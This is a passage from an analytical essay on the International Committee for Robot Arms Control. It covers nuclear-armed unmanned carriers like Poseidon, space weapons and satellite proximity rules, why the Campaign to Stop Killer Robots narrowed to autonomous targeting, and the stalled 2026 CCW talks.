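Altmann's concern about short warning could apply to Poseidon if it waited near its target. At its reported speed, it would take around 40 hours to cover 5,000 km. From 100 km off a coast, it would need less than an hour, and the defender might not notice it at all. The Russian expert Dmitry Boltenkov told Izvestia that it could wait somewhere in the ocean and set off when it received a signal. This is close to the loitering that Sparrow feared from drones.

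Defenders of Poseidon could also cite the stability criterion in its favor. A slow weapon that can survive a first strike and then retaliate gives Russia less reason to fire early, and Boltenkov presented Poseidon mainly as a means of retaliation. This argument would be more persuasive if Russia didn't already have missile submarines and mobile land-based missiles that can retaliate.

### What still limits nuclear carriers

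New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's central limits, and no negotiations have begun. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The association considers this useful but "woefully insufficient", because the same three countries have held such a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results.

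An extension of the central limits would not have stopped Poseidon or Burevestnik, because neither is a long-range ballistic missile or a heavy bomber. The Arms Control Association now wants the five countries to freeze the size of their nuclear forces. A freeze could cover the new carriers only if negotiators write it to include every means of delivery.

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids states from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast, which might restrict where Russia's Poseidon underwater drone could wait. Russia could argue that a vehicle resting on the bottom is no more fixed there than a submarine is. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans nuclear weapons regardless of what carries them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

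### Who decides to launch

A ban on unmanned carriers would not ensure that a human decides to use nuclear weapons, because a government could still let a computer order an attack by crewed bombers. Requiring a human decision would take a separate rule, and that rule alone would still allow a president to order the launch of an unmanned missile.

Governments have done more to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons than to restrict the unmanned vehicles that could carry them. In 2022 the US, Britain and France committed to human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political statements with no inspections, and Russia joined neither. They would also permit a weapon like Poseidon if a person gave the order,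 even if it then travelled on its own for two days.

### Weapons in orbit

Russia may soon break ICRAC's nuclear and space rules with a single launch. German media reported on 23 November 2026 that NATO intelligence expects Russia to put a nuclear-armed satellite into orbit before the end of the year (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports unfounded, and the German government would not confirm them. William Alberque, a former NATO official, said a nuclear explosion in orbit would probably destroy Russia's own satellites and China's along with the target.

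The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, to which Russia belongs, already forbids nuclear-armed satellites, along with any other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It contains no general ban on conventional weapons there, a gap that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out to the UN in *Weapons* (2015). ICRAC's space proposal was meant to close that gap.

The wording of this proposal hardly changed. "Robot space weapons" became "robotic space weapons" in 2010, and the 2014 version no longer mentions development, deployment and use separately. Altmann thought the word "robot" made little difference because nearly all weapons in space would be unmanned. He therefore merged the proposal into a general ban on space weapons, which he and the physicist Jürgen Scheffran had worked on in 2003. A general ban also avoids another problem with the Pentagon's definition, which excludes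 satellites as well as missiles.

In 2013 Altmann called a complete prohibition "a realistic goal". The US and Russia had refrained from testing anti-satellite weapons for several years in the 1980s and early 1990s, which suggested that they could do so again. He was especially worried that small satellites might attack the satellites that warn of missile launches. A government that suddenly lost its warning satellites could mistake a technical failure for the start of a nuclear war.

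His optimism now looks misplaced. On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, acknowledged for the first time that the US has weapons in orbit. A general said the next day that the weapons can defend US forces against "space-enabled attacks". Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) infers that the US might use them to protect its own satellites and to attack satellites that help an enemy on the ground. China warned against turning space into a "battlefield", according to CBS News' *U.S. confirms for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026).

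Officials have not disclosed how many weapons there are or how they work. West (2026), in *U.S. Weapons in Orbit*, cites independent analysts who suspect that the weapons jam satellites temporarily, partly because the US has long worried about debris. If so, a ban would have to cover devices that do no physical damage and may look much like communications satellites.

### Satellites that can repair or disable

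To repair a satellite in orbit, another spacecraft has to match its path, approach slowly and take hold of it. The spacecraft can then refuel the satellite or move it to a better orbit. It could also use the same engine, cameras and arm to push the satellite out of position or break off an antenna. An inspector who examined the spacecraft before launch would find equipment suitable for both jobs and could not tell from it how the operator would later use the spacecraft.

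The Red Cross uses "dual-use" for a different problem in space. Most satellites that armies rely on also serve civilians, so an attack on one could interrupt health care and other essential services for millions of people. This is an argument for protecting satellites from any kind of attack.

Altmann proposed traffic rules and more transparency for docking satellites. He did not work out the details, but such rules could require an operator to announce an approach in advance and keep a minimum distance from satellites whose owners have not agreed to it. Other countries could check this with telescopes and radar, without looking inside the spacecraft. An unannounced approach would then be a clear violation. The rules would not remove the ability to attack, and a country that had decided on war could ignore them.

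Such rules would have plenty to regulate. US officials said in March 2025 that China was rehearsing close manoeuvres in low orbit, which one general described as "dogfighting". In September 2026, US Space Command held its first live exercise of manoeuvres in three kinds of orbit. ABC News' *Lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026) reports that secrecy extends even to weapons already in orbit.

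### Tests, interceptors and the UN talks

Governments have made the most progress on limiting tests that destroy satellites. In April 2022 the US pledged not to conduct any more of them with ground-launched missiles, and in December the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same. China and Russia voted against the resolution, the Arms Control Association reports. Other countries can easily observe such a test because they can track the debris it scatters. But the pledge still allows states to keep the missiles and to test jammers or docking satellites.

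Russia and China prefer a treaty that would forbid states to place weapons in space. They proposed one in 2008 and revised it in 2014. The US rightly objected that the draft had no means of verification and did not cover missiles fired at satellites from the ground, the type China had used to destroy one of its own satellites in 2007. The revised draft also defines a space weapon as an object produced or converted to do damage, so whether an object counts as a weapon depends on what its maker intended. A definition based on capability would be too broad, because it would cover every repair satellite.

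Supporters of rules on behaviour reply that states can prohibit an act without first agreeing on what a weapon is. The European Union told the Conference on Disarmament in August 2026 that it wants norms of responsible behaviour alongside future binding agreements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space* (2026). Starting with behaviour seems more promising, because states can see what a satellite does long before they can agree on its purpose. Russia has shown little interest even in restating existing law. In April 2024 it vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the Outer Space Treaty.

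The definition would cause less trouble with space-based interceptors, which destroy missiles in flight and so are weapons on any reasonable definition. In January 2025 Trump ordered their development for the planned US missile defence, now called Golden Dome, and the Space Force awarded the first prototype contracts that November. The US would need many of them, because a satellite in low orbit stays within reach of any one launch site for only a few minutes. Other countries would probably notice a fleet of that size. A ban on interceptors would therefore be easier to define and check than one on docking satellites, but the US would have to abandon a defence programme that its president has championed.

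The UN has had an arms race in space on its agenda since the early 1980s, but West writes that states have still agreed on very little. Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026) relays a report that the second year of the current talks in Geneva ended with almost no results. West told the reporters that the opposing sides seemed to be living in two different worlds.

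## How the agenda narrowed to autonomous targeting

By May 2014, less than five years after the founding statement, governments were discussing autonomous weapons at the UN. ICRAC's other proposals had no comparable success. ICRAC had also allied with organisations that had helped win bans on landmines and cluster bombs, and these partners wanted to campaign only on autonomous weapons.

### The coalition

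Peter Asaro told a campaign conference in April 2013 that the founders had looked early on to the treaty banning landmines as a model and realised they would need non-governmental organisations, though they had only a "very sketchy idea" of how these worked. Noel Sharkey said that seeking a response through the media since 2007 had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel". Both speeches appear in Mary Wareham's *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013).

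One of ICRAC's early contacts was Richard Moyes, who had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Altmann and colleagues do not date the contact, but recall that he shared many of their concerns and discussed them with other organisations. *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), a study of six disarmament campaigns, reports that Moyes expressed interest in a ban on autonomous weapons in March 2008, eighteen months before ICRAC existed. He found little support in the organisation he then worked for. In 2011 he and Thomas Nash founded Article 36, which left them free to work on any weapon. Article 36 publicly called for a ban on autonomous weapons in March 2012.

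Human Rights Watch, a much larger organisation, approached ICRAC in February 2012. According to the founders, the contact was about autonomous weapons from the beginning. Human Rights Watch wanted to discuss how the problems ICRAC had raised about these weapons related to international humanitarian law.

Accounts of how the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was founded differ. According to the founders, Human Rights Watch met ICRAC, Article 36 and three other groups in New York in October 2012, and they decided to campaign for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. The campaign's *Campaigner’s Kit* (2019) gives the same month and lists ICRAC among the co-founders. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen date the meeting to 17 November, do not list ICRAC as a participant and report that Human Rights Watch invited Sharkey afterwards. October seems more likely, because the founders were writing within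 a year of the meeting and Asaro also mentioned a New York meeting that month. But if Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen are right about who attended, ICRAC had little say in the campaign's goal.

Human Rights Watch published its report *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012, and the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomous weapons within days. The founders called it a directive for developing such weapons. Steve Goose, who headed the arms division at Human Rights Watch, read it as a commitment not to acquire them for five to ten years unless senior officials made an exception.

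The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London on 23 April 2013. On 15 November, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" the following May. ICRAC's *The Road to Geneva* called this mandate a "huge success".

### Drones at the London conference

About 65 campaigners from 30 organisations met the day before the launch. The organisations included Drone Wars UK, the American peace group CODEPINK and the legal charity Reprieve, all of which opposed drone strikes. The organisers told the campaigners that the campaign would not demand a ban on armed drones, but promised that it would speak about them carefully.

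Goose told listeners who thought drones were bad to consider what would come next, when nobody would decide on the target or pull the trigger. Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, had first learned about autonomous weapons while writing an article on drones.

Asaro reported from an ethics workshop that the argument for human control could make drones with human operators look like "good" systems. Participants replied that campaigners could still oppose drones on other grounds, and that a ban on autonomous weapons would eventually influence those debates too. Participants in a technical workshop similarly worried that if the campaign drew a line around unacceptable weapons, people might think it accepted everything outside the line.

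Participants in the workshop on law noted that an agreement on weapons in outer space might be worth examining as a possible legal precedent, but they had not "thought about [it] in detail". By then, ICRAC had been calling for a ban on robotic space weapons for more than three years.

### ICRAC's texts of 2014

The experts met in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Two days later, Sharkey (2014) published an announcement, *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*. The title implies that ICRAC had fulfilled the whole mission, but Sharkey claims only the "first part" and quotes two of the five points. In July, ICRAC adopted a new mission statement.

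| Subject | September 2009 | Announcement of May 2014 | Mission statement of July 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold of armed conflict | For discussion | Quoted | Omitted |
| Autonomous weapons | Discuss a prohibition | Quoted, without the principle that machines should not decide to kill | Prohibit by treaty |
| Remotely operated vehicles | Discuss limits on range, weapons and threatening deployment | Omitted | Discuss "limitations, regulation and transparency" |
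| Nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles | Discuss a ban | Omitted | Discuss a ban on new kinds of carrier |
| Robotic space weapons | Discuss a prohibition | Omitted | Discuss a prohibition |

Even the claim about the "first part" was overstated, because the founders had treated the threshold of conflict as a problem with military robots in general, while the Geneva meeting dealt only with autonomous ones. Sharkey then committed ICRAC to working for a legal ban on autonomous weapons and said nothing about the remaining three points.

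The July statement restored the other proposals. They had no less standing than in 2009, when the founders had asked only for discussion of all five points, but ICRAC now wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. They had less standing than in the Berlin Statement of 2010, in which the majority had declared what a treaty regime should prohibit or restrict. Sauer, who posted the new statement, ended by promising further work towards a ban on autonomous weapons and mentioned no plans for the other proposals.

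ICRAC never formally withdrew the wider programme. In May 2026, it still presented the 2009 text on its website as its mission statement, with all five points and the endorsement of all members. The page is weak evidence of ICRAC's current priorities, since it doesn't reflect the changes of 2014. But it suggests that ICRAC narrowed its agenda by changing where it put its effort.

Individual members continued some of the wider work. Altmann published his detailed proposal for limiting armed drones two months after the campaign's launch. Sparrow had argued for limiting all armed drones because they lower the threshold of conflict. ICRAC came to use this argument as a further reason to ban autonomous weapons, writing in a later 2014 post that unmanned systems in general make it easier to resort to force and that autonomy might worsen the problem.

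### Why did the agenda narrow?

ICRAC seems never to have published its reason for narrowing its agenda. The founders recall that Human Rights Watch came to them about humanitarian law, but they don't say that this led them to drop any other issues. Explanations therefore depend on what ICRAC's partners said about their own work and on what scholars have inferred.

The best-supported explanation for the narrowing is the partners' reliance on humanitarian law. Wareham, who coordinated the campaign for Human Rights Watch, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, "We don't do arms control." She called its work "humanitarian disarmament", which puts the protection of civilians first. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies how campaigners choose their causes, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva in November 2012 that Human Rights Watch's mandate required it to refer to human rights and humanitarian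 law.

This approach leaves little room for the three neglected proposals. An operator can use a drone lawfully, and humanitarian law doesn't limit how far the drone may fly or how close to a border it may patrol in peacetime. A nuclear weapon does the same harm to civilians whether or not its carrier has a crew. Most robotic space weapons would attack other machines, although these may include satellites that civilians depend on.

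It explains the partners' choice better than ICRAC's, since ICRAC could have pursued the other proposals separately. But several founders were already inclined toward the same focus. Sharkey had objected to autonomous weapons mainly because they could not comply with humanitarian law, and in 2010 even Altmann had called the problems of humanitarian law the most pressing. A small group of academics would also have had limited time for a second campaign, though no founder is on record as giving that reason.

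The choice of forum explains less of the narrowing. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was unsuitable for a ban on unmanned vehicles carrying nuclear weapons, but states could have discussed armed drones there, because those are conventional weapons. The coalition had also settled on its goal in autumn 2012, and campaigners at the later London conference still thought it too early to choose a forum for negotiations. The CCW's mandate at most reinforced a decision the coalition had already made.

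Campaigners also thought a weapon would be easier to stop before armies had it. Goose told the London conference that the absence of finished autonomous weapons was "both a disadvantage and a big advantage". No government had an explicit policy of acquiring such weapons, and states had agreed in 1995 to ban blinding lasers before any army used them widely. Armed drones, by contrast, were already in service, and the countries that had them were using them more. That is a good reason to leave out drones, but it doesn't explain the other omissions. No country was known to have a nuclear-armed drone in 2012, so banning those would have been just as preventive.

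Carpenter emphasised the message. She thought people had confused autonomous weapons with drones, and that opponents had used too many different arguments, from robots' inability to recognise civilians to the danger of more wars. *Losing Humanity* classified weapons by the human's role and concentrated on protecting civilians. A commenter signing as Mark objected that a treaty "should address restrictions on drones as well" and that the threat of robotic warfare went beyond harm to civilians. Carpenter replied that experienced campaigners often use the part of an argument most likely to persuade their audience and omit the rest "for purely strategic reasons". She was interpreting Human Rights Watch's choice as an outside scholar, and did not claim to know ICRAC's motives.

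Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen doubt that anyone can reduce the case against autonomous weapons to a simple message. The London workshops support both views, since participants readily agreed that humans must control attacks but found it much harder to say how much control is enough.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen explain the campaign by the careers and contacts of its staff. They interviewed campaigners, mapped links between organisations' websites and traced people's jobs. The treaty on cluster munitions had come into force in August 2010, which left experienced staff looking for a new subject. Of the eight organisations on the new campaign's steering committee, seven had worked closely on the landmine campaign or had leaders who did. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen conclude that the campaigners chose to argue on humanitarian grounds and seek a complete ban because they knew how to run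 that kind of campaign.

The study's account is convincing about who ran the campaign and why it resembled earlier ones, but less convincing about the rivalry that supposedly started it. According to the study, Human Rights Watch acted soon after Article 36's public call in March 2012 to avoid losing control of the issue. But if the founders remember correctly, Human Rights Watch had contacted ICRAC the month before that call. The authors also contrast the campaign's demand for a ban with ICRAC's supposed preference for regulation, although ICRAC had proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons since 2009.

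Their research suggests another reason for leaving out unmanned vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons had existed since 2007, and Article 36 and Pax Christi joined its steering committee in 2012. They could oppose all nuclear weapons through that campaign, so they had little need for a separate ban on these vehicles. This is an inference, as neither organisation is quoted as saying so.

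### Did narrowing work?

The narrowing of the agenda coincided with success. Representatives of 87 countries attended the Geneva meeting in 2014. Five states called for a ban, and none of the 24 that spoke about the next steps opposed further talks. ICRAC reported that experienced participants in the CCW had never seen a topic reach the agenda so quickly.

But ICRAC gained a powerful partner, Human Rights Watch, as it narrowed its work, so the two effects are hard to separate. Carpenter's research suggests that the partner mattered more. She considers the involvement of Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross the most important factor in whether a weapons campaign becomes prominent. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, she recalls that other campaigners had virtually ignored ICRAC until Human Rights Watch published its report. A broader programme with the same backing might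 also have done well, but Human Rights Watch would probably not have backed it.

In the same article, Carpenter asked why humanitarian campaigners had chosen a weapon that didn't yet exist over drones, which already concerned the public. Chris Jenks, an academic who had researched drones for the Pentagon, was more critical. In Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?*, he argued that the campaign's definition, weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention", already covered systems in use. One was the US Patriot air defence system, which mistook a British fighter for a missile in 2003 and shot it down, killing two people. Wareham answered that Patriots were "absolutely not" within the proposed ban and that governments would decide the definition.

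Jenks has a point about the wording. ICRAC had excluded Patriot and similar defences on the grounds that they are "automatic" rather than autonomous and protect human life, but the definition he quoted makes neither distinction. He is less persuasive when he traces much of the campaign to "post-drone angst", meaning disappointment with the outcome of the debate on drones. That may describe some of the groups that joined, but Sharkey and Moyes had taken up autonomous weapons by 2008, when the debate on drones had hardly begun.

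The landmine model was also a poor fit. Campaigners against landmines could show photographs of people who had lost limbs. Laura Boillot of Article 36 told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that campaigners could not do this for weapons that nobody had used. A landmine is also a recognisable object, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon.

The legal argument has another weakness, which Mark raised in his comment on Carpenter's post. If machines learn to distinguish civilians from soldiers as well as people do, much of the humanitarian case disappears. The objection that machines should not decide to kill would remain, as would the arguments about arms races and accidental war. Better target recognition might even strengthen the last two, because governments would have fewer reasons to hold back. ICRAC's original programme relied on these arguments much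 more than *Losing Humanity* did.

Stop Killer Robots has since changed its emphasis. According to the website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, the campaign now seeks international law to "ensure human control over force". It has also taken up racial bias, gender and "digital dehumanisation", its term for how technology devalues people. These themes extend its concern with machine decisions but do not revive ICRAC's proposals about nuclear-armed unmanned vehicles or space weapons.

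### The talks in 2026

The CCW moved from informal meetings to a formal expert group in 2017, and in 2023 states told the group to draw up elements of a possible agreement. Support for negotiations on that basis has grown quickly, from 42 countries that Brazil spoke for in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

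A clear majority of states then came to the CCW's Review Conference in November wanting to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Russia and the United States weakened the text over several days, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" or a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three on the last morning, both phrases had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that they left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

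Elke Schwarz, a political theorist and vice-chair of ICRAC, called the result a "damp squib" and questioned whether the current framework for negotiations was viable. In 2014, ICRAC had noted that the CCW was notorious for letting promising proposals fade away, and had warned that countries interested in autonomous weapons might use the talks to stall.

Drones have returned to the discussion. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) attributes the demand for a treaty to the growing use of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere. But a treaty on autonomous weapons would not restrict any of those drones that are remotely operated.
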